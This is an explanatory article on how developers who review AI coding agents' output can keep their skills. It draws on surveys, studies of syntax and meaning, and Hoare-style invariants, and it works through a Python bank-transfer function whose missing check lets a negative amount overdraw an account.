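# Skill retention for software developers who oversee AI coding tools

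## The work of overseeing code that AI writes

Skill retention means keeping an ability over time, and skill decay means losing it through disuse. Both have become active topics in software development since 2025, because AI systems now write much of the code that developers used to write by hand. Developers spend more of their day telling these systems what to build and checking the results, for which they are still responsible. People disagree about what knowledge this work requires. The most common view is that developers can forget syntax, the exact notation of a programming language, because the AI supplies it, but must still be able to reason about what has to stay true while a program runs, how it can go wrong, and why its designers built it as they did.

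### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that completes programming tasks from instructions in ordinary language. It edits the text files that make up a program, called the code base, and runs commands and tests. It combines a language model, which produces text, with a program that carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples.

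Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a small job in which a developer tells the agent to fix a bug in authentication, the part of a product that checks who a user is. The agent searches for the relevant files, reads several, edits those that need it and runs the tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the product on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again until they all pass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code*. Earlier assistants worked in the open file and suggested the next few lines, so the developer still put the program together.

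According to Anthropic's *Introduction to agentic coding*, a vendor's account of its own product, a developer's part in the coding cycle shrinks with an agent to defining a goal, reviewing the proposed changes and approving them. Schieferdecker (2026), writing from a university, describes a similar division of work in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, in which people increasingly define the goals, constraints, quality requirements and responsibilities, while agents take over at least part of the planning, implementation and testing.

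An agent's work usually reaches the shared code through a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. The pull request shows the lines the change would remove and add, with a description of its purpose. In code review, a reviewer reads the proposal, comments on particular lines, asks for changes, and approves or rejects it before it joins the shared code. Developers reviewed one another's work this way long before agents existed, but the volume is new. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the public traces of coding agents, put Claude Code alone at about 1.9 million pull requests in one week of November 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

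### What the developer still does

Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, a study of how engineers' work changes when they use AI. The first round drew 158 eligible people and the second 101; 95 took part in both. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they spent less or more time on each of six tasks when using an assistant: designing, writing code, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), reviewing, testing and debugging. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing was the only task with an average rating above the midpoint of 3, at just 3.15.

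The 82% were comparing work with AI to work without it. Their answers don't show a decline over the six months, since 80% had already given the same answer in the first round. Between the rounds, the balance of the work shifted toward verification. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification, then subtracted the creation average from the verification average. Among the 88 people in this comparison, the difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 of a scale point, a statistically significant shift of moderate size, although none of the six tasks changed significantly on its own.

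The two researchers had expected more people to report extra time on review and testing. They suspect that engineers who judge a suggestion while writing code do not think of this as "code review", so the standard categories do not capture the effort. They call this *supervisory engineering work* and divide it into directing, evaluating and correcting. Directing means stating what one wants, supplying context and trying again when the output falls short. Evaluating means reading the output and deciding what to accept, modify or reject. Correcting means fixing errors and fitting the output into the existing code.

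Even directing an AI assistant can draw on technical knowledge. One participant asked an assistant to track the width of a component on a web page and got nothing usable. The request worked once the participant specified that the code should use a "reference", a mechanism in the programming library React. A current agent might well find that mechanism unaided, so the example is better evidence about the assistants of the time than about what directing will always require.

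Participants kept returning to another duty, which the definition leaves out. They held that engineers remained responsible for the code's correctness and consequences. One would not stake their reputation on an AI's answer without finding support for it elsewhere. When reviewing the work of colleagues who used AI heavily, another participant trusted them much less to know what their own code was doing.

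These findings rest on engineers' perceptions, which can be badly wrong. Vella and Blincoe cite a controlled trial in which AI tools made developers 19% slower, though the developers believed they had become 20% faster. The sample was drawn heavily from New Zealand and excluded anyone who had tried the tools and stopped using them. The study also predates current agents. The leading tools in both rounds were the chatbot ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which was then known mainly for completing lines of code. The questionnaires included questions about skill development, but the published paper does not report the answers. The study therefore documents what engineers felt they were doing less of, but not whether they became worse at it.

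A study of newer tools finds a similar division of labour. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers identified seven stages. A developer plans the task, monitors the agent or waits, and then reviews the finished work. If something is wrong, the developer either "teaches" the agent with a further instruction or fixes the code by hand. Sometimes the developer finishes by updating the standing guidance files the agent reads on later tasks.

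Two of these stages are relevant to skill retention. During the waiting stage, some developers started another agent on another task, and one mentioned watching YouTube, so they did not always follow how the agent produced the code. The last stage differs from that of the older model Park and colleagues started from, Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's last stage is called Learn, and in it the supervisor's own understanding improves. Developers working with agents often put the lesson into a file instead, which helps the agent next time but may not help the developer remember it.

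### How much code agents write in 2026

JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. From the same survey, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives an estimate of the share of code involved. Respondents attributed on average about 47% of their previous month's code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI assistance, and 27% to themselves alone. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.)

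These figures are self-reported too, and they vary widely around the average. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote no code without AI. About a quarter of senior developers passed the 80% mark, a larger share than among juniors, so the people with the most skill to lose are among those who leave the most coding to agents. Programmers in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

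The companies that build the models report higher shares. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) put AI-generated code at 75% of all new code in April and said that engineers approved it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's code base in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share was over 90%, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filing to go public. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported that in October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dismissed the percentage as no longer relevant, and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

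For reviewers, the volume of code may matter more than the percentage. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. They are still a fair measure of how much text someone must read or decide not to read.

### Forming a skill, keeping it, and knowing the code

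The complaint that AI makes developers forget how to program can refer to several different losses, and public debate tends to run them together.

Skill formation means gaining a new ability. A developer who asks an agent for a program in an unfamiliar language may deliver the program but learn little of the language. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants complained that "you get a working solution, but not understanding why". Such a developer loses no existing skill but misses out on one they might have developed.

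Skill retention concerns abilities that a person already has. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had written no code for about five months. If that person now takes longer than before to write a working program unaided, the skill has decayed. We can't tell from the remark whether this happened, because a lack of practice can cause decay but doesn't always.

Program comprehension is understanding a particular piece of code well enough to do a particular task. It is specific to one code base, and a developer can lose it without losing general programming ability. Another employee in the same document described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An excellent programmer can be in that position after a two-week holiday if agents have rewritten the module in the meantime. To prevent this, some developers in the online discussions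 that Park and colleagues analysed read the code while the agent was producing it, and one still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand because doing so forces a person to understand what the agent is building.

A developer can lose the ability to write code alone, knowledge of the system, or the habit of learning new skills, and still keep the other two. For example, an engineer may have looked after a payment system for ten years and let agents write all its code for the last two. She may know the system thoroughly and learn new techniques every month, yet struggle to write a page of code alone. Her colleague may write fluently and keep learning, but no longer be able to explain the system because he has stopped reading the code that agents add. A third engineer may know the system and keep her old skills through regular practice, but learn no new ones because she hands each unfamiliar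 problem to an agent.

Hindered skill formation, skill decay and poor comprehension of particular code also require different evidence. To test whether AI hinders skill formation, a researcher can let some learners use it and others not, then compare both groups on a new task without it. Testing for decay requires measuring the same ability before and after a period of disuse. To test comprehension, the researcher has to ask about the particular code. If a developer does badly on questions about a program that an agent wrote an hour ago, that shows poor comprehension of the program but is little evidence that skills built over ten years are fading. The remedies also differ. A developer may regain an understanding of a small module by reading it for an afternoon, but learning to debug takes longer.

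### A function to review

A short example makes it possible to ask what a reviewer has to know. Suppose a bank's developers ask an agent for a function that moves money between two accounts. A function is a named piece of a program that other parts can run, or "call", with values of their choosing. The agent opens a pull request with the following code, in the language Python:

```python
def transfer(src, dst, amount, request_id):
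    if request_id in done:
        return
    if balance[src] < amount:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount
    done.add(request_id)
```

Two data stores exist outside the function. `balance` holds the amount of money in each account, in cents, and `done` holds the identifiers of past requests. Both are in permanent storage, and the system saves every change to either one before the next line runs.

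The first line names the function and its four inputs: the source account, the destination account, the amount, and an identifier that the customer's banking app attaches to the request. If the app gets no reply, perhaps because the phone lost its connection, it resends the request with the same identifier. The second line therefore checks whether `done` already contains the identifier. If it does, `return` on the third line ends the function without moving any money.

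The fourth line compares the source account's balance with the amount. If the balance is too low, `raise` on the fifth line ends the function before the transfer and passes an error, "insufficient funds", to the code that called the function. Otherwise, the sixth line subtracts the amount from the source account, the seventh adds it to the destination account, and the eighth records the identifier in `done`.

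Suppose account A holds 500 cents and account B holds 200. A call to transfer 100 from A to B under the identifier `r1` leaves 400 in A and 300 in B, and records `r1`. Repeating the call stops at the third line and changes nothing. A call to transfer 900 from A under a new identifier fails with the error and leaves both balances unchanged. The agent has written tests for these three calls, all three pass, and the pull request is waiting for a developer's approval.

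## Remembering syntax and knowing what code means

People who say that AI is making them forget syntax usually mean syntax recall, the ability to produce a language's exact notation and function names from memory. Anyone who writes the transfer function by hand must remember that Python signals an error with `raise`, while JavaScript uses `throw`, that Python's error for an unacceptable value is `ValueError`, and that an `if` line ends in a colon. A coding agent supplies all of this, but the developer who approves the pull request still has to read it, which requires other knowledge that people tend to lump together with recall when they talk about "syntax".

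Recognition is knowing what notation means when you see it. A reviewer who sees `balance[src] -= amount` needs to know that `-=` subtracts and stores the result, but doesn't need to recall the symbol unprompted.

Semantics is what a construct does when the program runs. Someone might recognise `raise` as the word that reports an error without knowing that it also ends the function. They would think the program carries on to the subtraction after reporting the error, and wrongly conclude that the function lets customers overdraw their accounts.

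A developer can also understand the concepts of a library, a collection of ready-made code, without remembering any of its syntax. The engineer in Vella and Blincoe's survey who asked for a React "reference" knew the concept and let the assistant supply the syntax.

### The syntactic/semantic model

Researchers distinguished syntax from meaning long before AI could write code. In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) proposed a model of what programmers keep in memory and how they use it. In their model, new information enters short-term memory, which holds about seven items, while long-term memory stores the programmer's permanent knowledge. The programmer combines information from both in working memory to solve a problem.

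The model divides long-term knowledge of programming into two kinds. Semantic knowledge consists of general concepts that don't depend on a particular language. These range from what an assignment does (it stores a value under a name) to how to sort a list or handle transactions in an airline reservation system. Syntactic knowledge covers details such as the format of a statement or the names of library functions. Shneiderman and Mayer described it as more precise and more arbitrary, and "hence more easily forgotten". People learn it by rote, separately for each language, and new details can interfere with old ones. For example, students who had learned FORTRAN before PASCAL often left out the colon that PASCAL requires in an assignment. The model explains that a second language is usually much easier to learn than the first because the concepts carry over.

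On this account, reading a program means turning notation into meaning. Programmers recognise what a group of lines does, rather than memorising the lines, then treat the group as one unit, or "chunk", and combine chunks until they understand the whole program. An experienced reader of the transfer function might end up with three chunks: ignore a repeated request, refuse if there isn't enough money, otherwise move the money and record the request.

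In one of the experiments behind the model, 24 first-term students and 24 advanced programmers answered questions about short FORTRAN programs. The programs expressed conditions with either a logical IF, which states the condition directly, or an arithmetic IF, which computes a number and jumps to one of three places in the program depending on whether the result is negative, zero or positive. The beginners understood the logical IF better. The advanced group did equally well with both, apparently because they converted either notation into the same meaning.

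The other experiment tested memory. Seventy-nine people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, studied two FORTRAN programs of about 20 statements each and wrote down what they could remember. One program was intact, and the other had its lines shuffled. Non-programmers did about equally badly on both. Professionals recalled the intact program very well and the shuffled one poorly, and their mistakes tended to preserve the meaning. They would swap two statements whose order made no difference, or rename a variable throughout.

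These results are good evidence that experienced readers store meaning rather than text. They are much weaker evidence for the important claim about skill retention, that knowledge of syntax fades faster than knowledge of concepts. The participants recalled a program they had just studied, and the experiment did not test how much FORTRAN they would remember after a year without it. The professionals also needed FORTRAN's notation to write the program down again, as Shneiderman and Mayer acknowledge.

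According to the history in Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), later researchers kept the distinction but complicated the account of reading. Adelson found that experts remember code in larger chunks than novices do, and that the experts' chunks contain more information about meaning than about notation. Brooks argued that readers also start by guessing what a program is for, then look in the code for familiar signs that support the guess. Pennington's studies suggested that even experts work out the order in which statements run before they grasp the program's purpose. In 1995 von Mayrhauser and Vans combined several of these accounts into one model, in which readers switch between strategies. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* distinguishes theorists who take a "schema-based approach", which stresses semantic structures, from those who take a "control-flow approach", which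 stresses syntactic ones.

The idea that readers build up meaning from chunks therefore still holds, but it explains only part of how they understand code. Wyrich cautions that common measures of comprehension mostly do not correlate with one another. Two experiments on "understanding code" may therefore have measured different things.

### The argument for letting syntax go

James Phoenix, a developer who writes about coding agents, divides programming into two layers in his March 2026 notes, *AI Leverage Without Skill Atrophy*. "Mechanical implementation" covers syntax, loops, routine operations on stored records, and connecting functions to one another. Phoenix rates AI as excellent at this layer and sees little risk of harmful atrophy in handing it over. "System reasoning" covers architecture, invariants, failure modes, debugging, performance, and how a program's data changes as it runs.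 He rates AI as weak at this layer, which is open to dispute, and the risk of atrophy as high. Shen and Tamkin drew a similar line in their experiment on learning with AI by leaving code-writing questions out of the quiz, although syntax had caused trouble in their pilot.

Phoenix presents the layers in a table without spelling out the argument, which seems to need three premises: notation is easy to look up, AI supplies it reliably, and forgetting it leaves a person's system reasoning intact. If all three are true, system reasoning is the only layer that needs protecting.

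Developers can look up forgotten syntax only if they know there is something to look up. Shneiderman and Mayer treated errors of notation as trivial because the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, rejects them, and the programmer can find the correct form in a manual. But a reviewer who misreads a valid line gets no error message, and so has no reason to open the manual.

There is fairly strong evidence that AI writes syntax reliably. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that he had typed practically no code since December. Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) lists what an experienced developer at the software consultancy had to correct a year earlier, and syntax appears to be a minor part of it. The agents ran the code and tried to fix the errors they found. Some of the code still didn't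 work, but most of the corrections concerned diagnosis and design. For example, when a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit instead of finding out why the build used so much. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the case for leaving syntax to them is stronger now.

Karpathy's experience supports the remaining premise, that forgetting notation does not harm reasoning. In his notes on working with agents, summarised in *Karpathy on Claude Code*, he reports that his ability to write code by hand has started to atrophy. He considers writing and reading code different skills, and thinks people can review code well even when they struggle to write it.

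The transfer function shows why this is plausible. Here it is in JavaScript:

```javascript
function transfer(src, dst, amount, requestId) {
  if (done.has(requestId)) return;
  if (balance[src] < amount) throw new Error("insufficient funds");
  balance[src] -= amount;
  balance[dst] += amount;
  done.add(requestId);
}
```

A developer who has read the Python version can follow this one without having written any JavaScript. The braces and the word `throw` are new, but the logic is the same. If the agent had put the balance check after the subtraction, the function would be wrong in both languages for the same reason, and a reviewer could see that without being able to write either language.

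In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all of them professionals, review three changes to a text editor written in Java, with defects planted in the code. Experience with Java had almost no correlation with the number of defects a reviewer found (0.04, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). General professional experience (0.24) and regular practice in code review (0.20) had modest correlations. This offers some indirect support for the idea that most of what reviewers need is not tied to one language. But these are only correlations in a small group, and reviewers with less Java experience may well have known similar languages. The results also don't cover people who have forgotten how to write code, since 47 of the 50 reviewers programmed at least weekly.

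Phoenix doesn't believe that developers can safely stop writing code. He lists simulating a program's execution in one's head and "writing code from first principles" among the abilities that weaken after years of accepting AI output, and he says that manual coding maintains the skill. His two layers therefore don't neatly match what a developer may stop practising, because "syntax", in his first layer, covers both how a construct is spelled and what it does.

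### When a small mark carries the meaning

In some constructs, the notation gives little hint of the behaviour, or even suggests the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent writes a Python function that adds an entry to a customer's bank statement. If the caller doesn't pass in an existing statement, the function is meant to start a new one:

```python
def add_entry(entry, statement=[]):
    statement.append(entry)
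    return statement

print(add_entry("Ana: rent, 900"))
print(add_entry("Ben: salary, 2400"))
```

The square brackets stand for an empty list, and `statement=[]` makes that list the default, the value that Python uses when the caller leaves the input out. `append` adds the entry to the end of the list. Most people who read the first line for its general sense would expect each call to start with an empty list, so that Ana and Ben each get a statement with one entry. The program prints this:

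```
['Ana: rent, 900']
['Ana: rent, 900', 'Ben: salary, 2400']
```

Ben's statement contains Ana's rent because Python creates the default list once, when it runs the function definition, and reuses it in every later call that relies on the default. The first call puts Ana's entry into that list, and the second adds Ben's after it. A test that calls the function only once still passes.

In JavaScript, a function that begins `function addEntry(entry, statement = [])` gets a new list on every call that omits `statement`, so Ben's statement would be correct. A developer with ten years of JavaScript may therefore read the Python line easily and still misunderstand it. The transfer function could move between the two languages because each line does much the same thing in both, whereas the nearly identical notation in `add_entry` has different effects.

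Python's `is` and `==` cause a similar problem. `==` tests whether two values are equal, and `is` tests whether they are the same object in memory. The standard version of Python keeps one shared copy of each small whole number, so if an agent uses `is` to compare two amounts of 100 cents, the result is right, but it may be wrong for two separately calculated amounts of 100,000 cents. Tests that use only small amounts won't reveal the mistake.

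A missing word can do more damage. Python has asynchronous functions, which let a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from another computer. The caller normally puts `await` in front of the call to get the result. The bank might protect transfers with the line `if await may_transfer(user):`, where `may_transfer` returns true or false. If an agent leaves out `await`, the call returns an object that represents unfinished work, which Python treats as true, so every user passes the check. Python may print a warning about the missing `await`, but the program keeps running.

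Automatic checkers catch many of these mistakes, and a good agent may rarely make them. The examples show that a reviewer can misjudge a valid line by reading it for its general sense, but they don't show how often agents write such lines.

A reviewer needs only some knowledge of syntax. The usual repair for `add_entry` is to make the default `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and create the list inside the function. A reviewer doesn't need to remember that, because the agent can write the repair. The reviewer only needs to notice the brackets in the first line and know that Python will reuse the list.

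This knowledge is hard to classify in the 1979 model because it concerns meaning yet applies to only one language. Shneiderman and Mayer place some comparable details, such as the range of whole numbers a machine can handle, close to syntax, as highly detailed information that people learn through repeated experience and easily forget. If they were right, a developer who no longer works closely with Python could forget the warning about default lists as well as the spelling of `ValueError`.

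### Whether reading survives without writing

The argument for letting recall of syntax fade assumes that people can still recognise code they no longer write. Bolici, Crowston and colleagues question this in *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*. They say researchers typically think that interpreting code depends on the skill of writing it, which AI replaces. If so, a reviewer's judgment would eventually weaken too.

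The two studies that Bolici and colleagues cite for this don't obviously support it. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that students in Collins and White's study could understand pieces of code but struggled to write anything of similar complexity. The other study, by Lopez and colleagues, found that reading skills were prerequisites for writing skills. Both findings suggest that reading comes first, at least among learners. Neither shows what happens to a developer who wrote code for ten years and then stopped.

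Writing may still contribute something that reading an agent's output doesn't. Boykis (2026), in *We should be more tired than the model*, describes finishing agent sessions with all the outward signs of having written code but none of the mental processes of writing it by hand. One of her remedies is to write the first version herself and have the agent review it. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests how writing might help. Someone who writes `statement=[]` and spends an afternoon looking for the resulting bug has a reason to remember it, while someone who approves the same line may never think about it.

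### Fluent reading and working memory

Another argument for staying familiar with notation is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. If reviewers have to puzzle out what each symbol means, they have less capacity left to work out how the lines affect one another. With practice, reading the notation becomes automatic, which frees that capacity for harder reasoning.

The limit on working memory is well established. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, studied tracing, which means working through a program in one's head with particular values. In their first experiment, 15 people saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then had to recall the value for each name. They remembered an average of 6.5 values when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, a difference that was not statistically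 significant. Scores varied widely, and five people averaged nine or more with both kinds of name.

Tracing even one call of the transfer function means keeping track of about seven things: two accounts, their balances, the amount, the identifier, and whether `done` contains it. A reviewer can take notes or run the program, which the participants were not allowed to do. But Crichton and colleagues cite research in which expert programmers fell back on tracing when code didn't resemble a pattern they knew. To trace such code, a reviewer needs to know exactly what each construct does.

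Forty-five of the reviewers in Baum and colleagues' code review experiment took a working memory test. Their scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of "delocalised" defects they found, which are defects that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. For all other defects the correlation was practically zero. This fits the capacity argument, since relating distant parts of a program should be harder when working memory is full. The time reviewers spent was a stronger factor than their memory.

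The same experiment shows that knowing the notation is not enough to find a defect. One planted defect swapped two inputs in a function call, like writing `transfer(dst, src, amount, request_id)` when `src` should come first. In a small change, 38 of 50 reviewers found a swap of this kind. Of the 25 people who reviewed one larger change before any other large one, only 9 found a particular swap in it. The reviewers were working professionals who presumably knew how function calls work. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger change overloaded the reviewers or whether they put in less effort.

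None of this shows that fluency in notation frees the capacity. Baum and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to showing it. Bergersen and Gustafsson found that working memory affects programming performance through programming knowledge, which grows with experience. Crk and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they read code and found signs of lower mental load in the more experienced readers. But experience includes much more than syntax.

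Computing education researchers have tested syntax practice more directly. In *Syntax exercises in CS1*, Edwards, Ditton and colleagues (2020) gave students in an introductory Python course sets of 20 to 60 tiny exercises before each class, three times a week for five weeks. The exercises required almost no problem solving. In a typical one, students changed a loop that counted to 10 so that it counted to 12. The exercises were meant to make notation automatic so that students could concentrate on solving problems. These students had higher exam scores and fewer dropouts than students who took the course a semester earlier without the exercises.

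Each group had roughly 250 students, but the groups took the course in different semesters, and the second group also did extra work. The first exam included questions on notation, such as how to mark a comment, so some of the gain may reflect practice at what the exam tested. An earlier controlled study by Leinonen and colleagues, which Edwards and colleagues discuss, found no statistically significant effect from a different kind of syntax exercise. All these students were beginners, and no classroom experiment can show how much reading experienced developers need to do to stay fluent.

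### What an overseer can afford to forget

On this evidence, a developer who oversees agents doesn't need to be able to write syntax from memory. Someone who can't remember whether Python has `raise` or `throw` loses a few seconds when writing by hand and no time when reviewing. The developer still needs to recognize syntax and know what constructs do in the language under review, including cases where the notation is misleading.

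The evidence that reviewers need to recognise syntax and know what code means is stronger than the evidence that their recall of syntax can fade without harm. The first claim rests on behaviour that anyone can check by running `add_entry`, although a team with good automatic checkers will depend less on each reviewer's knowledge. The second rests on reports such as Karpathy's, a weak correlation among reviewers who all still knew how to program, and studies of learners who could read more than they could write. A proper test would follow experienced developers through a long period without writing code and measure their recall and their reading separately. If both declined together, developers would have to keep writing some code by hand to stay good at reading it.

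The conclusion is also specific to each language. Agents make it easy for developers to approve code in a language they have never learned. Their gaps in that language aren't caused by forgetting. The JavaScript developer who approves `add_entry` may have excellent recall and years of experience, but has never had a reason to learn when Python creates a default list.

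## Invariants: what must stay true whatever the code does

A reviewer who knows Python can read all eight lines of the transfer function correctly and still miss its serious defect. To find it, the reviewer must know what has to remain true of the bank's data, then check that the code keeps it true for every possible input. Such a requirement is an invariant, a statement about a program's data that must be true at stated points in every run. Phoenix puts invariants in the layer of programming that developers should protect from atrophy.

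### Preconditions and postconditions

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation for exact claims about code, building on earlier work by Floyd. In its modern form, a Hoare triple looks like this:

```
{P} C {Q}
```

C is a piece of code, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. This triple is true of the sixth line of the transfer function:

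```
{balance[src] >= amount}  balance[src] -= amount  {balance[src] >= 0}
```

If an account holds at least the amount, subtracting the amount can't take it below zero. The triple doesn't cover an account that holds less, so earlier code has to rule that case out. The fourth and fifth lines of the function do this.

A postcondition describes the result of one piece of code. After a successful transfer between two different accounts, the source balance should be lower by the amount transferred, the destination balance higher by the same amount, and every other balance unchanged. A data invariant is a rule about stored data that every function that changes the data has to preserve, including functions an agent adds later. When the data and its functions are grouped into a unit called a class, the rule is called a class invariant. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that one well-chosen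 class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of single functions, which leaves reviewers much less to read.

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before each pass through a loop. It lets a person reason about the loop without knowing how many passes it will make.

### A small proof about a loop

Hoare's own example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. In Python it looks like this:

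```python
def divide(x, y):
    r = x
    q = 0
    while r >= y:
        r = r - y
        q = q + 1
    return q, r
```

`while` repeats the two indented lines below it as long as `r >= y` is true. To divide 17 by 5, the function subtracts 5 three times, so `r` goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and `q` counts up to 3. The answer is 3, remainder 2. The precondition is that neither number is negative. The postcondition is that x = y × q + r and r < y.

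The proof uses the loop invariant x = y × q + r and has three steps, usually called initiation, consecution and sufficiency (*Not All Invariants Are Equal*, 2026).

- **True at the start.** Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is x, so y × q + r = y × 0 + x = x.
- **Preserved by each pass.** Suppose the invariant is true before a pass. The pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1. The new value of the right-hand side is y × (q + 1) + (r − y), which simplifies to y × q + r, and this still equals x.
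- **Sufficient at the end.** The loop stops only when r < y. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.

The argument covers every run that finishes, however many passes it takes, but it does not show that a run will finish. If y is 0, each subtraction leaves r unchanged and the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because it only describes runs that end. Hoare pointed out this limit. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) therefore lists termination as a separate part of proving a procedure correct, along with establishing its postconditions and meeting the preconditions of any other procedures it calls.

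The precondition matters too. If x is −7 and y is 2, the loop never runs and the function returns quotient 0 and remainder −7. This satisfies the stated postcondition, since −7 = 2 × 0 + (−7) and −7 < 2, but it isn't what most people mean by a remainder. Hoare avoided the problem by allowing only nonnegative numbers.

Finding a suitable invariant is usually harder than checking it. "q is never negative" is true at the start and stays true after each pass, but we learn nothing about the answer from it. A statement can also hold throughout a run for a reason that isn't obvious. In an example from *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, y starts at 100 and falls by 5 on each pass until it is no longer above zero. It never becomes negative, but only because 100 is a multiple of 5. If someone changes the starting value to 98, y ends at −2. A developer who had only watched y stay at zero or above in many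 runs would not expect this.

### Three invariants of the transfer function

The transfer function contains no loop, but the bank runs it again and again, so the same reasoning works with each call in place of a pass. If a statement is true of the bank's data at the start and every call preserves it, it is true after any number of calls. Three such statements matter here:

- The total of all balances stays the same.
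- No balance is below zero.
- Each request takes effect at most once.

These invariants come from the bank's rules, and a reviewer can't derive them from the code alone. A bank that offered overdrafts would drop the rule against negative balances, and one that charged transfer fees would have to restate the rule about the total.

The statements only need to be true between calls. Between the sixth and seventh lines, the money has left the source account but hasn't reached the destination, so the total is temporarily wrong. The reasoning below assumes that each call runs without interruption, but a crash or a simultaneous transfer can break that assumption.

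The total stays the same whatever the amount, because one line subtracts that amount and the next adds it back elsewhere. The rule about requests also holds, because the function moves money only if the identifier is not yet in `done`, then adds the identifier to `done`.

To check the rule against negative balances, the reviewer has to consider both accounts. The source is safe because the function has already compared its balance with the amount. The destination held zero or more before the transfer, so adding the amount can make it negative only if the amount is negative, and nothing in the function rules out a negative amount.

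### A transfer of −50

Suppose account A holds 100 cents, account B holds 20, and someone requests a transfer of −50 from A to B. The fourth line checks whether 100 is less than −50. It isn't, so the function continues. Subtracting −50 from A's balance raises it to 150, and adding −50 to B's balance lowers it to −30.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| After | 150 | −30 | 120 |

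A's owner has taken 50 cents from account B, which held only 20. The total is unchanged and the request has taken effect once, but B's balance is below zero.

The agent's three tests use amounts of 100 and 900 cents and do not reveal the defect. Together they run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. A thousand more tests with ordinary amounts would also pass, because the function preserves all three invariants whenever the amount is zero or more. Even a test with −50 would pass if it compared only the totals. In 1969, Hoare described how programmers try a reasonably wide variety of cases, find that they work, and come to believe that the program always will.

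A tool that generates random inputs could find the defect in seconds, but someone would first have to include negative amounts among the inputs and tell the tool that no balance may fall below zero.

PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a guide for website security testers, describes the same defect in a bank transfer. The defect is easy to miss during development and testing, partly because the web form may reject a minus sign. An attacker can bypass the form by altering the request after it leaves the browser.

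The defect also occurs in real products. Acunetix, a security company, published a tester's account of finding it in a popular Android payment app, where an attacker could take more from another user than that user had. The app's makers have since fixed it. A report from an audit competition run by Immunefi describes a similar flaw in financial software on a blockchain that let a sender raise their own balance and then withdraw all the funds.

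MITRE's *CWE-839*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers the general mistake of checking a value against a maximum but not a minimum. It suggests using a type of number that can't be negative or adding an explicit check. Python's ordinary whole numbers can always be negative, so the transfer function needs a check before it compares the balance:

```python
    if amount <= 0:
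        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
```

These lines complete the argument about the destination account. They also settle whether a transfer of zero is allowed, since it would break none of the three invariants. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) points out that people use "positive" to mean either "above zero" or "not negative", so someone who knows the bank has to decide which rule it wants.

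A good agent may well add this check without being asked. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to notice that the check is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong line.

### How well programmers judge AI-written postconditions

An agent can help by writing the expected properties as assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program with an error if a given condition is false. Because assertions are usually shorter than the code they describe, some researchers have proposed that people review the assertions instead of the code. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

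Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both written by AI. Each participant saw ten functions, each with one of its two postconditions. Participants judged whether the postcondition was correct, assuming the function was, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

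Participants approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so their approval is only weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. Their average confidence was about 4 for both kinds, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who approved one spent 97.

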